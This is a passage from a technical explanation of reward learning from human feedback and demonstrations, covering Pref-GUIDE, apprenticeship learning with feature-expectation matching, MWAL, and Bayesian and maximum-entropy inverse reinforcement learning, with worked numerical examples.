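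Suppose a trainer first rates exploring at 0.6 and standing still at 0.2. Later the trainer expects more, and rates heading for the treasure at 0.5 and exploring at −0.2. If exploring is rated equally often in both periods, its average rating is 0.2, the same as for standing still, so a model fitted to the ratings scores the two equally. Comparing actions within each period ranks them correctly, with heading for the treasure first, exploring second and standing still last.

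Pref-GUIDE's window moves forward one rating at a time, so a 10-minute session of 1,200 ratings yields about 53,600 comparisons. Many are repeats, because the same two neighbouring ratings can appear together in nine windows.

A second version pools the judgements of all 50 people. Each person's model votes on every pair of behaviours, including pairs from other people's sessions. If 35 models rank A higher, 10 rank B higher and 5 rank them equally, A's score is (35 + 2.5)/50 = 0.75. A final model learns from these scores, so a close vote has less influence than a near-unanimous one.

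With the 15 top-scoring trainers, comparisons from individual people beat GUIDE's fitted ratings in all three tasks, but with all 50 trainers they did slightly worse than GUIDE at finding treasure. Comparing ratings locally cannot make up for feedback that is poor from one moment to the next. Voting beat both GUIDE and the individual comparisons in every task with both groups of trainers. In the two maze games, it also beat a reward that experts had designed from distances and the area explored.

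In the maze games, voting worked better than a single model trained on everyone's comparisons, but in Bowling the single model did better. Averaging also makes sense here because all the trainers wanted a high score. If half of a car's passengers want speed and half want comfort, their disagreement reflects different goals rather than noise, and a vote would produce a compromise that neither group asked for.

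### Drift, fatigue or progress?

Ji and Chen attribute the inconsistent ratings to *drift*, a gradual change in what trainers expect. But each of the similar-looking clips they compared contains only three images, and the trainer had seen what came before. The same view of a corridor may deserve praise if the learner has just arrived and criticism if it has wandered there for ten seconds. GUIDE's fixed delay could also match a rating with the wrong clip.

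Pref-GUIDE's results offer some evidence that the ratings change slowly. When Ji and Chen removed the 5-second limit and compared ratings from the whole session, the learners did worse. If the ratings varied only through independent random errors, comparing ratings far apart in time should be about as reliable as comparing ones close together. A slow change could have at least three causes: the trainer's standards may rise with time, the trainer may get tired, or the trainer may be judging each action against how well the learner now performs.

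These causes are hard to separate in the GUIDE recordings because the learner generally improves during a session. Arumugam and colleagues have the same problem in Minecraft. They interpret the falling number of key presses as policy dependence, although two trainers who knew the algorithm might also have lost interest. The patrol task gives their interpretation some support, because feedback increased again near the end when the learner temporarily forgot what to do, which tiredness alone would not explain.

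An experiment could separate the causes by showing trainers an early, clumsy version of the learner late in the session, without telling them. If they judge progress, they should become more generous again once they have watched it for a while. If their standards depend only on time, they should rate it more harshly than they did at the start. Tired trainers should move the pointer less and respond more slowly, whichever learner they are watching. GUIDE saved versions of each learner throughout training, which could have been used for such a test.

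The answer would affect the choice of method. Comparing feedback given within a few seconds works for any slow change in the trainer's standards, whatever the cause. COACH, however, needs praise to fade because the learner has mastered an action. If praise fades because the trainer is tired, silence no longer means that the behaviour is right, and mistakes go uncorrected.

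## How did Abbeel and Ng learn a task from demonstrations?

The expert finishes a demonstration before the learner starts, so, unlike with key presses, nobody has to work out which action a late signal was about, and the expert's standards cannot shift as the learner improves. Abbeel and Ng's 2004 method reduces the recorded demonstrations to a short list of averages, such as how much time the expert spends in the right lane or in contact with another car. It then searches for a policy with nearly the same averages.

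### What the designer supplies

The designer chooses k features, each with a value from 0 to 1. The method assumes that the expert's true reward is a weighted sum of these features, R*(s) = w*·φ(s), where φ(s) lists the feature values in state s and the weights w* are unknown. Weights can be negative, but their absolute values must add up to at most 1, which keeps the reward between −1 and 1. For a fixed set of features, this limit only sets the scale of the reward, because multiplying every weight by the same positive number does not change which policy is best.

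The program also needs the rest of the decision problem, the MDP\R, and must be able to calculate or simulate what happens after each action. Finally, it needs an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, a *solver*, that finds the best policy for any reward function it is given.

The method needs only recordings of the expert's states, whereas behavioural cloning also needs the actions. The expert doesn't have to be optimal, but the learner will perform poorly if the demonstration is poor.

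### Why matching the averages is enough

The *feature expectations* of a policy are the expected discounted totals of the features:

μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …]

The feature expectations are a list of k numbers, one for each feature. Suppose γ = 0.9 and a car is in the right lane at steps 0, 1 and 3 of a short trip. The total for the right-lane feature is 1 + 0.9 + 0.729 ≈ 2.63, and the feature expectation is the average of such totals over many trips. This average cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ) = 10. The program estimates the expert's feature expectations, μ_E, by averaging the totals in the recordings.

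Since the reward is a weighted sum of features, the expected return is the same weighted sum of their totals:

V(π) = w*·μ(π)

The weights are unknown, but the program can compute μ for any policy it tries. If a policy's totals are close to the expert's, its return must also be close, whatever the weights are:

|w*·μ(π) − w*·μ_E| ≤ ‖w*‖ × ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ 1 × ε = ε

The double bars mean the length of a list of numbers, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. The first step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which states that a weighted sum of differences cannot exceed the length of the weights times the length of the differences. The second step holds because weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1 have a length of at most 1, and because the designer accepts a distance of at most ε from the expert's totals.

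For example, suppose the first feature is driving in the right lane and the second is having a clear road ahead. The expert's totals are (6, 3) and a policy's are (5.5, 3.5), so the distance between them is 0.71. If the true weights are 0.7 and 0.3, the expert's return is 5.1 and the policy's is 4.9. If the expert dislikes a clear road and the weights are 0.5 and −0.5, the returns are 1.5 and 1.0. No permitted weights can make the two returns differ by more than 0.71.

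The 2026 textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* still teaches this argument, but it requires the totals to match from every starting state. Abbeel and Ng require them to match only on average over the starting states.

### Two ways to find a matching policy

The first algorithm, the *max-margin* method, builds up a collection of policies:

1. Start with any policy and compute its feature expectations.
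2. Find the weights, with a length of at most 1, that give the expert the largest lead over the best policy in the collection. Call this lead t.
3. Stop if t is no more than ε.
4. Run the solver with these weights as the reward, and add the policy it finds to the collection.
5. Compute the new policy's feature expectations and return to step 2.

Step 2 is the inverse reinforcement learning part. Written out, it makes t as large as possible subject to

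w·μ_E ≥ w·μⱼ + t for every policy j in the collection

A support vector machine, a standard method for separating two classes of examples, does the same calculation. One class contains only the expert, and the other contains all the policies found so far. Each pass finds a reward on which the expert scores higher than all of those policies, and the solver then finds the policy that does best on that reward. The search ends when there is no reward on which the expert leads them all by more than ε.

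The second algorithm, the *projection* method, replaces this optimization with simple arithmetic. It keeps a single point, μ̄, which is the feature expectations of a mix of the policies so far. The weights are the difference between the expert and this point, μ_E − μ̄. After the solver returns a policy with feature expectations μ, the method draws a line from μ̄ to μ and moves to the point on it nearest the expert:

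λ = (μ − μ̄)·(μ_E − μ̄) / ‖μ − μ̄‖²

new μ̄ = μ̄ + λ(μ − μ̄)

Take the expert with totals (6, 3) again, and a first policy with (2, 2). The weights are (4, 1), and the distance is √(16 + 1) = 4.12. Suppose the solver returns a policy at (8, 1). On this reward it scores 4 × 8 + 1 = 33, against the expert's 27. The line from the first policy to the new one runs in the direction (6, −1), so

λ = (6 × 4 − 1 × 1)/(6² + 1²) = 23/37 = 0.622

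The new point is (2 + 0.622 × 6, 2 − 0.622) = (5.73, 1.38), and the distance to the expert has fallen from 4.12 to 1.64.

The program can reach these totals on average even if no single policy has them. Before each trip, it picks the policy at (8, 1) with probability 0.62 and the first policy otherwise, then follows that policy until the trip ends.

The next weights are (0.27, 1.62). The mix now almost matches the expert on the right lane but has too little clear road, so the reward is mostly for clear road. Each pass's weights therefore reflect what the current mix still lacks, which may be quite different from what the expert wants.

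Suppose the solver now returns a policy at (5, 6). A second projection moves a third of the way towards it, to (5.49, 2.92), and the distance falls to 0.52. The max-margin method would be finished with the same three policies, because it considers every mix of them, and one with 15% of the first, 48% of the second and 37% of the third matches the expert exactly. The projection method cannot reach this mix in two steps because it never changes the ratio of the first policy to the second, and it leaves the first with a share of 25%.

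Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues (2019), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe*, identified the projection method as a case of an optimization algorithm that Frank and Wolfe published in 1956. A known improvement to that algorithm, the *away step*, directly reduces the share of a policy that moves the mix in the wrong direction. In the example, one away step would cut the first policy's share from 25.2% to 14.5% and the distance from 0.52 to 0.05. Zahavy and colleagues proved that with away steps the error shrinks exponentially, at a rate that depends on the task. The version with away steps also converged faster in their tests on a 5-by-5 grid and a driving simulator.

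When either algorithm stops, someone still has to choose what to run. The designer can look through the policies and pick an acceptable one. Whatever the true weights are, at least one policy in the collection does as well as the expert to within ε, but which one depends on the weights. The designer needs to inspect at most k + 1 policies, because a mix of that many can reproduce any mix of the full collection.

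The other option is to run the closest mix of policies, which needs no human judgement but can behave strangely. A mix of a timid driver and a reckless one can have the same feature expectations as a sensible expert, although no single trip looks like the expert's. Zahavy and colleagues describe a way to convert a mix into one policy with the same feature expectations, which picks a random action in each state instead of a random policy for each trip.

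### What the theorems guarantee

Abbeel and Ng prove two results. The first limits the number of passes. Both algorithms stop after a number of passes that is at most of the order of

k/((1 − γ)²ε²) × log(k/((1 − γ)ε))

Each pass multiplies the distance by at most √k/√(k + (1 − γ)²ε²) until it falls to ε. With k = 64 features, γ = 0.99 and ε = 10, this factor is 0.99992. The starting distance could be as large as 800, so the distance is guaranteed to reach ε only within about 56,000 passes. Abbeel and Ng ran 30 passes in their driving experiment.

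The second result concerns the number of demonstrations, m. The recordings give only an estimate of the expert's feature expectations, and a bad estimate leads the learner to match the wrong totals. To keep the learner's return within ε of the expert's with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to have

m ≥ 2k/(ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ)

With the same numbers and δ = 0.05, this is 128/0.01 × 7.85, or about 100,000 demonstrations. Even then the accuracy is only modest, because an ε of 10 is a tenth of the largest possible return, 1/(1 − γ) = 100. Halving ε would quadruple the number of demonstrations.

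The required number of demonstrations is so high because the proof covers the worst case in several ways at once. It reserves half of ε for estimation errors and requires all 64 totals to be within 0.625 of their true values, on a scale that runs to 100. It also allows for totals that vary as much as possible between recordings and for true weights that fall wherever the errors are largest. However, the number of states does not appear in the formula, so a larger map needs no more demonstrations if the list of features stays the same.

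Later work reduced the number of demonstrations required, though not to a practical level. Syed and Schapire's *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2007) gave a bound without the leading factor k. They believed that this part of their analysis also applies to the projection method. In the example above, their formula requires about 14,000 demonstrations if there are no other sources of error. With fewer than nine features, it requires more demonstrations than the original formula.

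Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested that bound with the projection method on 200 random 9-by-9 grids. The bound guaranteed only that the learner's return was within 142.59 of the best possible after one demonstration, and within 47.53 after nine. Returns in these grids can never differ by more than 10, so neither figure was informative.

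Brown and Niekum's bound gives more weight to rewards that make the expert's actions likely. After one demonstration, it gave a limit of 0.94 on the loss, which the older bound would need 23,146 demonstrations to guarantee. Across the experiment, the true loss was below the calculated limit in 98% of cases. The improvement depends on a model of how experts choose actions, which Abbeel and Ng do not use.

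Trinh, Chen and Brown (2022), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar gap. For small grids, the 2004 bound required between 64,963 and 1,624,056 demonstrations, depending on the accuracy wanted. On a 5-by-5 grid, their own method, which uses the same kind of model, brought the calculated limit on the loss close to zero after five or six demonstrations, each showing a single correct action. The theorem proves that a finite number of demonstrations is always enough, but its bound is a poor guide to how many an expert should record.

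### The grid experiment

Abbeel and Ng's first test used a grid of 128 by 128 cells, divided into 64 square regions. Each region had one feature, equal to 1 when the learner was inside that region. About nine regions in ten had no reward, and the others had random positive rewards that the learner could not see. A move failed 30% of the time and sent the learner in a random direction. The expert followed the best policy for the hidden reward, with γ = 0.99.

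The researchers compared their method with three forms of direct imitation:

- The first repeated the expert's action in any cell where it had seen the expert, and moved at random elsewhere.
- The second used the expert's action frequencies in each region, so that it moved north 70% of the time if the expert had done so there.
- The third always took the expert's most common action in the region.

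Inverse reinforcement learning needed far fewer demonstrations than the other methods to come close to the expert's performance. It needed even fewer when Abbeel and Ng gave it the list of regions that had a reward, without the size of each reward. The two methods based on regions never reached the expert's level, because a good route needs different actions in different parts of a region. They still did better than cell-by-cell copying when there were few demonstrations, because cell-by-cell copying then spent most of its time in cells missing from the recordings, where one random move can lead even further from anything the expert did.

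The comparison favours inverse reinforcement learning in three ways. The algorithm had the exact transition probabilities and a solver that could use them, while the imitators had only the recordings. The hidden reward was an exact weighted sum of the algorithm's features. The researchers also scored the algorithm by the best policy in its collection, which they could identify only because they knew the reward. Even so, the result shows how much a learner can gain from a compact description of the goal. The algorithm had to estimate 64 numbers, whereas the cell-by-cell copier had to learn an action for each of 16,384 cells.

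### Five ways to drive

For the second test, one of the researchers drove in the highway simulator for two minutes in each of five styles. The "nice" driver avoided collisions above all and preferred lanes further to the right. The "nasty" driver hit as many cars as possible. The "right lane nice" driver stayed in the right lane but left the road to avoid cars there. The "right lane nasty" driver drove beside the road and came back to hit cars in the right lane. The "middle lane" driver stayed in the middle and ignored other cars.

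There were 15 features: five for the car's position across the road and ten for the distance to the nearest car in its lane. After 30 passes for each style, the researchers picked a policy by inspection. They published six of the features, which give these shares of driving time:

| Style | In collision: expert | In collision: learner | Middle lane: expert | Middle lane: learner | Right lane: expert | Right lane: learner |
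|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice | 0.0% | 0.0% | 20.3% | 22.9% | 59.8% | 60.4% |
| Nasty | 11.7% | 13.3% | 46.7% | 32.0% | 47.0% | 57.6% |
| Right lane nice | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 70.6% | 74.5% |
| Right lane nasty | 6.0% | 5.7% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 29.1% | 26.7% |
| Middle lane | 6.0% | 5.4% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The method reproduced crashing as readily as safe driving. The nasty learner spent slightly more time in collisions than its teacher. It matched its teacher's choice of lanes less closely than the nice learner matched its own, but the method did not always copy bad driving less closely. Over all six published features, the distance between teacher and learner was 0.19 for nasty, 0.05 for nice and 0.04 for right lane nasty.

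The weights behind the selected policies mostly make sense too. Collisions have a weight of −0.08 for the nice style and +0.23 for the nasty one. For the middle-lane driver, who crashed out of indifference, collisions have a weight of only 0.01 and the middle lane has a weight of 0.81.

A two-minute recording was enough for a learner to imitate a driving style, probably because its 1,200 time steps include many encounters with other cars, which makes its averages fairly stable. But the experiment had no true reward to measure the learners against, and Abbeel and Ng claim only that the learners imitated each style qualitatively. The researcher who picked the final policies had to recognise the right style, so the demonstration was not the only human input.

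### Features that nobody listed

The guarantee covers only the learner's return, because both algorithms stop as soon as the totals match, even if the last weights don't resemble the expert's.

A more serious problem arises when the expert cares about something missing from the list of features. If the features can closely approximate the true reward in every state, the loss is limited. In Syed and Schapire's analysis, an error of e in the reward at each step adds at most 2e/(1 − γ) to the possible loss. At γ = 0.99, an error of 0.05 can therefore add 10 to the loss, as much as ε in the earlier example.

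Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, show how badly matching feature expectations can go wrong when the learner lacks the right features. In their example, five cells in a row have rewards in the proportions −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The expert walks to the right-hand end and alternates between the last two cells, earning an average of 0.75 a step. The learner's only feature shows whether it is in the middle cell. A policy that walks to the left-hand end and alternates between the first two cells has the same feature expectations but earns an average of −0.75 a step.

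More demonstrations would not help, because the match is already perfect. By performing worse, the expert could limit how badly the learner does. If the expert alternates between the third and fourth cells, it receives 0.25 a step, and the only other deterministic policy that matches it alternates between the third and second cells and receives −0.25 a step.

Haug and colleagues measure this danger with the *teaching risk*, ρ. When the learner simply lacks some of the features, ρ is the length of the missing part of the true weights, after scaling all the weights to a total length of 1. If the true weights are 0.8 and 0.6 and the learner lacks the second feature, ρ = 0.6. A learner that matches its own features to within ε can then fall short of the expert by up to

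ε + ρ × D

where D is the largest distance between the full feature expectations of any two policies. In the five-cell example ρ is 1, the highest possible value. The remedy is to give the learner more features, for instance by adding a sensor to the car, starting with whichever reduces ρ most.

Even a complete list of features can cause trouble if the scales are wrong. Suppose the designer records a crash as 0.01 instead of 1. The expert's weight on crashes would have to be 100 times as large to express the same dislike, which breaks the assumption that the weights add up to at most 1. A difference in crashes that matters a lot to the expert now barely affects the distance the program reduces.

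Neu and Szepesvári (2012), in *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods*, raised this objection and tested the max-margin method on 10-by-10 grids. They measured the squared difference between the learner's and the expert's action probabilities. The average error was 0.047 with the original features, 0.070 with randomly recombined features, and 0.247 with noise added to the features. Their own method, which adjusts the reward until the resulting policy agrees with the expert's actions, had an error of 0.016 with the noisy features.

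The noise result is clearer than the other, because the max-margin method's errors with the original features varied too much for the rise to 0.070 to mean much. The measure also favours Neu and Szepesvári's method, which minimizes disagreement with the expert's actions, whereas the max-margin method may choose different actions that lead to the same totals.

More recently, *Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching* (2024) noted that a designer generally cannot ensure that the features are rich enough to express the expert's reward. Its method still aims to match expected features, but it learns those features while it trains the policy. It also reduces the mismatch with the expert directly, without constructing a reward in each pass.

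### How a learner can beat its expert

Matching also prevents the learner from improving on a mediocre expert. In the two-feature example, the exact match gave a 15% share to the first policy, at (2, 2), which is worse than the expert on both features. Including it only lowers the average to the expert's level. An even mix of the other two policies, at (8, 1) and (5, 6), has totals of (6.5, 3.5) and beats the expert on both features. If more right lane and more clear road are both good, this mix is better whatever the weights are.

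Syed and Schapire build this kind of knowledge into the method. They assume that the designer knows the sign of every weight, and define the features so that more is always better: not being in a collision, for example, instead of being in one. The weights are then all zero or positive and add up to 1. Finding a policy becomes a game in which the learner chooses a mix of policies, ψ, and an opponent chooses the weights that make this mix look worst compared with the expert:

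v* = max over ψ of the min over w of [w·μ(ψ) − w·μ_E]

The value of the game, v*, is the largest lead over the expert that the learner can guarantee whatever the weights. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the value is the same if the opponent has to choose the weights first. The learner can then choose the best policy for those weights, which does at least as well as the expert, so v* is never negative. In the example, if these are the only policies available, v* is 0.5. The even mix has a lead of 0.5 on each feature, so the opponent gains nothing by changing the weights.

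Their algorithm, MWAL (Multiplicative Weights for Apprenticeship Learning), plays the game over many rounds:

1. Give every feature the same weight.
2. Use the solver to find the best policy for the current weights.
3. Compare the policy's feature expectations with the expert's. Multiply each feature's weight by a factor below 1, which is smaller the further the policy is ahead of the expert on that feature.
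4. Rescale the weights so that they add up to 1, and return to step 2.
5. After the last round, run a mix that gives every round's policy the same probability.

In the example, equal weights lead the solver to the policy at (5, 6), which has less right-lane driving than the expert, so the weight on the right lane grows from round to round. When it passes 62.5%, the policy at (8, 1) becomes better and the weight starts to fall. The solver then switches back and forth, and over enough rounds the mix of the two policies approaches half and half.

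For the final mix, Syed and Schapire prove that

V(ψ) ≥ V(expert) + v* − ε

with high probability, given enough rounds and demonstrations. The projection method keeps the return of its mix within ε of the expert's in both directions, while this guarantee has no upper limit. The number of rounds also grows only with the logarithm of the number of features. Going from 64 to 128 features adds a sixth to it, whereas the limit for the projection method more than doubles.

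They compared the two methods in a small driving simulator with three features: avoiding collisions, staying on the road, and speed.

| Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-road events per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast expert | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Projection, from the fast expert | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| MWAL, from the fast expert | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad expert | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Projection, from the bad expert | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
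| MWAL, from the bad expert | Medium | 0 | 0 |
| MWAL, with no expert | Medium | 0 | 0 |

The projection method reproduced both experts' faults exactly. MWAL halved the fast expert's collisions, but its policy still crashed once every two seconds. The comparison with the expert prevented the learner from slowing down to avoid these crashes, because the true reward might have put all its weight on speed, and any slower policy would then have done worse than the expert.

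When given the bad expert's demonstrations, MWAL drove just as it did with no demonstration. In the version without an expert, the program sets the expert's totals to zero and looks for the policy with the best worst-case return. The improvement over the bad expert therefore came from the designer's knowledge that speed is good and that collisions and leaving the road are bad.

When the designer does not know a feature's sign, Syed and Schapire recommend including both the feature and its negative. If the designer does this for every feature, v* falls to zero and the learner goes back to imitating the expert. If the designer gets a sign wrong, the learner may do more of something the expert was trying to avoid.

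They also sketch how to drop the assumption of known dynamics. The program estimates the transition probabilities from the expert's recordings and treats any action the expert rarely took as leading to a dead end. The number of recordings needed grows with the cube of the number of states, so the method is impractical for a grid like the one with 16,384 cells.

Later researchers have kept the game and changed how they solve it. In *Apprenticeship learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization*, Junca and Leiva (2025) trace this work to 2008, when Syed and others replaced the repeated calls to a solver with a single linear program. Abbeel and Ng had suggested a similar approach at the end of their paper. In Junca and Leiva's own version, the designer supplies a rough guess at the whole cost function (a reward function with the sign reversed) instead of the sign of each weight. The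 program then solves for a cost function and a policy together, with a penalty on cost functions that differ from the guess. The policy must do at least as well as the expert under the learned cost, and the expert may be suboptimal. Without the penalty, the problem reduces to the earlier game, where the cost function must be inferred from the demonstrations alone.

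## Which of the many rewards that fit the behaviour is the right one?

Abbeel and Ng's learner can perform as well as an expert without knowing what the expert wants, because it stops as soon as its averages match the expert's. This is enough while the road and traffic stay the same, but if the road changes, the expert's averages may be impossible to reach or no longer worth reaching, and the learner needs the reward itself. Many rewards fit any recording, and some of them lead to bad choices elsewhere.

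### A condition that zero satisfies

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell's paper from 2000, characterizes all the rewards that make a given policy optimal. Take a task with n states, a known discount factor and a reward R(s) that depends only on the state. Call the expert's choice action 1, whatever it happens to be in each state. The expert's policy is optimal if and only if, for every other action a,

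(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

in every row. The terms are:

- R is the list of the n rewards.
- P₁ is a table with one row per state, which gives the probability of each next state after the expert's action. Pₐ is the same table for action a.
- I is the identity matrix, and (I − γP₁)⁻¹ equals I + γP₁ + γ²P₁² + … Multiplying it by R adds up the discounted rewards that follow from each state, so the result is V, the value of every state under the expert's policy.

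The condition is therefore P₁V ≥ PₐV, meaning that the expert's action leads, on average, to a next state at least as valuable as any other action would. Oh's 2026 course slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive this from the fact that an optimal action maximizes R(s) plus γ times the expected value of the next state. R(s) is the same for every action, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

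Suppose a road has a left lane and a right lane, and the driver always chooses to be in the right lane on the next step. Then V(right) = R(right)/(1 − γ) and V(left) = R(left) + γV(right), so V(right) − V(left) = R(right) − R(left). The condition reduces to R(right) ≥ R(left), so rewards of 0 for left and 100 for right fit the behaviour as well as −5 for left and −4 for right.

If R is zero everywhere, then so is V. Both sides of P₁V ≥ PₐV are then zero, and the condition holds. It also holds for any other constant reward. These rewards fit every possible driver, so they are useless for choosing an action.

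Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the condition geometrically. Each inequality cuts the space of rewards in half through the origin, and the rewards that fit lie where all the halves overlap. The overlap can also be too thin to use. If an expert prefers place A to place B at one junction and B to A at another, although both places are one step away from either junction, only a reward that makes A and B exactly equal in value fits. In such a case, a tiny error in the estimated transition probabilities can leave no informative reward.

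### Ng and Russell's tie-breakers

To choose among the rewards that fit, Ng and Russell added two preferences. They wanted the expert's action to beat the next-best action by as much as possible, and they wanted the rewards to be small, with most of them zero. Write gap(s, a) for the row of the condition that belongs to state s. The program then has to

maximize Σₛ minₐ gap(s, a) − λ Σₛ |R(s)|

with every gap at least zero and every reward between −R_max and R_max. The limit is necessary because multiplying all the rewards by ten would multiply the gaps by ten. This is a *linear program*, a type of optimization problem that standard software solves quickly even when it is large.

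On the two-lane road, both gaps equal R(right) − R(left). With R_max = 1, the program has to maximize

2(R(right) − R(left)) − λ(|R(right)| + |R(left)|)

When λ is below 2, the chosen reward is +1 for the right lane and −1 for the left. When λ is above 2, it is zero for both, which is the useless reward that the preferences were supposed to exclude. The driver may like the right lane only slightly, and the recording gives no reason to choose +1 and −1 over +0.1 and 0.

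Komanduru and Honorio rule out zero directly by requiring every gap to be at least 1, then minimise the total absolute size of the rewards. On this road, rewards of (1, 0), (0.5, −0.5) and (0, −1) for the right and left lanes still tie.

For tasks with too many states to list, Ng and Russell replaced the separate rewards for each state with a weighted sum of features. Another version of their method used recordings of behaviour when the full policy was unknown. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) describes this version as following much the same loop as Abbeel and Ng's later max-margin method. Ng and Russell presented their preferences among rewards as heuristics and gave no argument that real experts' rewards satisfy them.

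### Different rewards, same choices

Zero is easy to recognise as a bad answer. Other wrong answers look perfectly reasonable. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) studied a way of changing a reward without changing the best policy in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. Give every state a number Φ(s), its *potential*, and add the discounted difference in potential to the reward for each step from s to s′:

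R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This is *potential shaping*. Suppose that going from A to B pays 1, B is final, and γ = 0.9. "Final" here means that the learner stays in B for ever and earns nothing more. Let the potential be 0 at A and 5 at B. Going now pays

1 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 5.5

and each step in B pays 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 5 = −0.5. The value of going is

5.5 − 0.5 × (0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 5.5 − 0.5 × 9 = 1

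as before. The learner gets 4.5 extra at the start and pays it back in instalments.

The same thing happens in any task, because each potential appears with a plus sign on arrival and a minus sign on the next step, so all of them cancel except the starting state's. Every action's long-run value in state s therefore falls by the same Φ(s), which leaves the order of the actions unchanged.

If the program ends the episode on arrival at B, the learner never receives the instalments, so going there is worth 5.5 and the learner would prefer it to another exit worth 3. To prevent this, the usual definition sets the potential of every final state to zero.

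Ng and colleagues were thinking of designers who add hints to a reward to speed up learning. They proved that potential shaping is the only change that is safe whatever the rest of the task looks like, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number. They traced some well-known failures to other kinds of hint. With γ = 1, the differences in potential around any loop add up to zero, so they cannot create the positive circuits that Knox and Stone describe, in which a learner gains reward by going in circles.

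The theorem implies that an expert who maximizes R behaves identically to one who maximizes R′, so inverse reinforcement learning cannot determine from any recording of the expert's behaviour which of the two rewards the expert had.

### Keeping every candidate, with a probability

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give every candidate reward a probability and update it with each observed action, rather than choosing a single reward.

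To do this, they need a *behaviour model*, an assumption about how a person's reward leads to actions. They use the *Boltzmann model*, in which better actions are exponentially more likely:

P(a | s, R) = e^(αQ\*(s, a)) / Σ e^(αQ\*(s, b))

The sum runs over all available actions b. Q\*(s, a) is the return from taking action a and behaving optimally afterwards, if the reward is R. α is how confident we are that the expert chooses well. Suppose Q\* is 8 for moving right and 7 for staying in the lane. The driver picks at random at α = 0, moves right 73% of the time at α = 1, and moves right 99% of the time at α = 5.

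Under this model a mistake makes a reward less likely without ruling it out. How often the expert chooses each action also reveals how much better it is, which a perfect expert never shows. (Doubling every reward and halving α gives the same probabilities, so the scale of the reward depends on the assumed α.)

Bayes' rule combines the model with a *prior*, the probability of each reward before any demonstrations:

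P(R | demonstrations) ∝ P(demonstrations | R) × P(R)

Ramachandran and Amir assume that the expert isn't experimenting and doesn't change policy over time, so they can multiply the probabilities of the separate actions. For example, two candidate rewards might have equal prior probability, with α = 1. Under the first, moving right is worth 2 more than staying, so the driver moves right with probability 0.88. Under the second, the driver is indifferent, so the probability is 0.5. If the driver moves right four times out of four, the probability of the first reward rises to 0.88⁴/(0.88⁴ + 0.5⁴) = 0.91. If the driver moves right three times and stays once, it rises only to 0.57.

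The example includes the denominator of the Boltzmann formula for each action. Ramachandran and Amir treat this denominator as a constant when they compare rewards, although it depends on R. Taken literally, their version favours rewards that are high everywhere, because these raise Q\* for any action the expert took.

The prior replaces Ng and Russell's tie-breakers. A Laplace prior makes most rewards close to zero, and a Beta prior suits tasks where a few goals are valuable and other states carry little reward. For an adventure game, the researchers used a prior that links the rewards of similar states, since whether a door is locked hardly matters once the player has the treasure. They also proved that, when the expert's policy is optimal and fully known, Ng and Russell's algorithm returns the most probable reward under a Laplace prior. Using a prior makes the preference for small rewards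 an explicit assumption that can be questioned or replaced.

A learner that can't tell which reward is right still has to choose a policy. Ramachandran and Amir proved that it loses least, on average over the remaining candidate rewards, if it follows the best policy for their mean. This is because a policy's return is a weighted sum of rewards, so its expected return over all the candidates equals its return under their mean. Suppose an exit has a 30% chance of being worth 10 and a 70% chance of being worth −5. The mean is −0.5, so the learner drives past unless driving on is worth even less.

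Computing the mean exactly is infeasible, so their program, PolicyWalk, samples rewards:

1. Start from a random reward and find its best policy.
2. Propose a neighbouring reward on a fine grid.
3. Check whether the current policy is still the best one. If it isn't, repair it, which usually takes only a few steps.
4. Move to the new reward if it is more probable. If it is less probable, move with a probability equal to the ratio of the two.
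5. Return to step 2, and finally average the rewards visited.

The researchers tested the Bayesian method on random tasks with 10 to 1,000 states. The experts were two programs, one that had stopped learning shortly before it became optimal and one that planned only a limited number of steps ahead. The Bayesian method recovered the rewards more accurately than Ng and Russell's algorithm and found better policies. The tests put Ng and Russell's algorithm at a disadvantage because it assumes a perfect expert, but the comparison is fair because people are imperfect too.

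### Maximum entropy

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from Abbeel and Ng's requirement that the learner's feature totals match the expert's. Many mixes of policies can meet it, so Ziebart and colleagues pick the distribution over whole paths that matches the totals and is otherwise as even as possible. The measure of evenness is *entropy*,

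−Σ P(ζ) log P(ζ)

where ζ (zeta) is a path and the sum runs over all paths. Any less even distribution would favour some paths for reasons that the features don't support.

The standard method for maximizing under constraints introduces one number θ for each feature. It gives log P(ζ) = θ·f(ζ) + a constant, where f(ζ) lists the path's feature counts. In other words,

P(ζ) = e^(θ·f(ζ)) / Z(θ), with Z(θ) = Σ e^(θ·f(ζ))

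The numbers θ act as reward weights. Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and better paths are exponentially more likely.

To find θ, the program makes the demonstrated paths as probable as it can. If f̃ is the expert's average feature count, the average log-probability of the demonstrations is

L(θ) = θ·f̃ − log Z(θ)

The gradient, the direction in which L rises fastest, has two parts. The gradient of θ·f̃ is f̃. For log Z it is

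Σ f(ζ) e^(θ·f(ζ)) / Z(θ) = Σ P(ζ) f(ζ)

which is the average feature count that the model expects. Hence

∇L(θ) = f̃ − Σ P(ζ) f(ζ)

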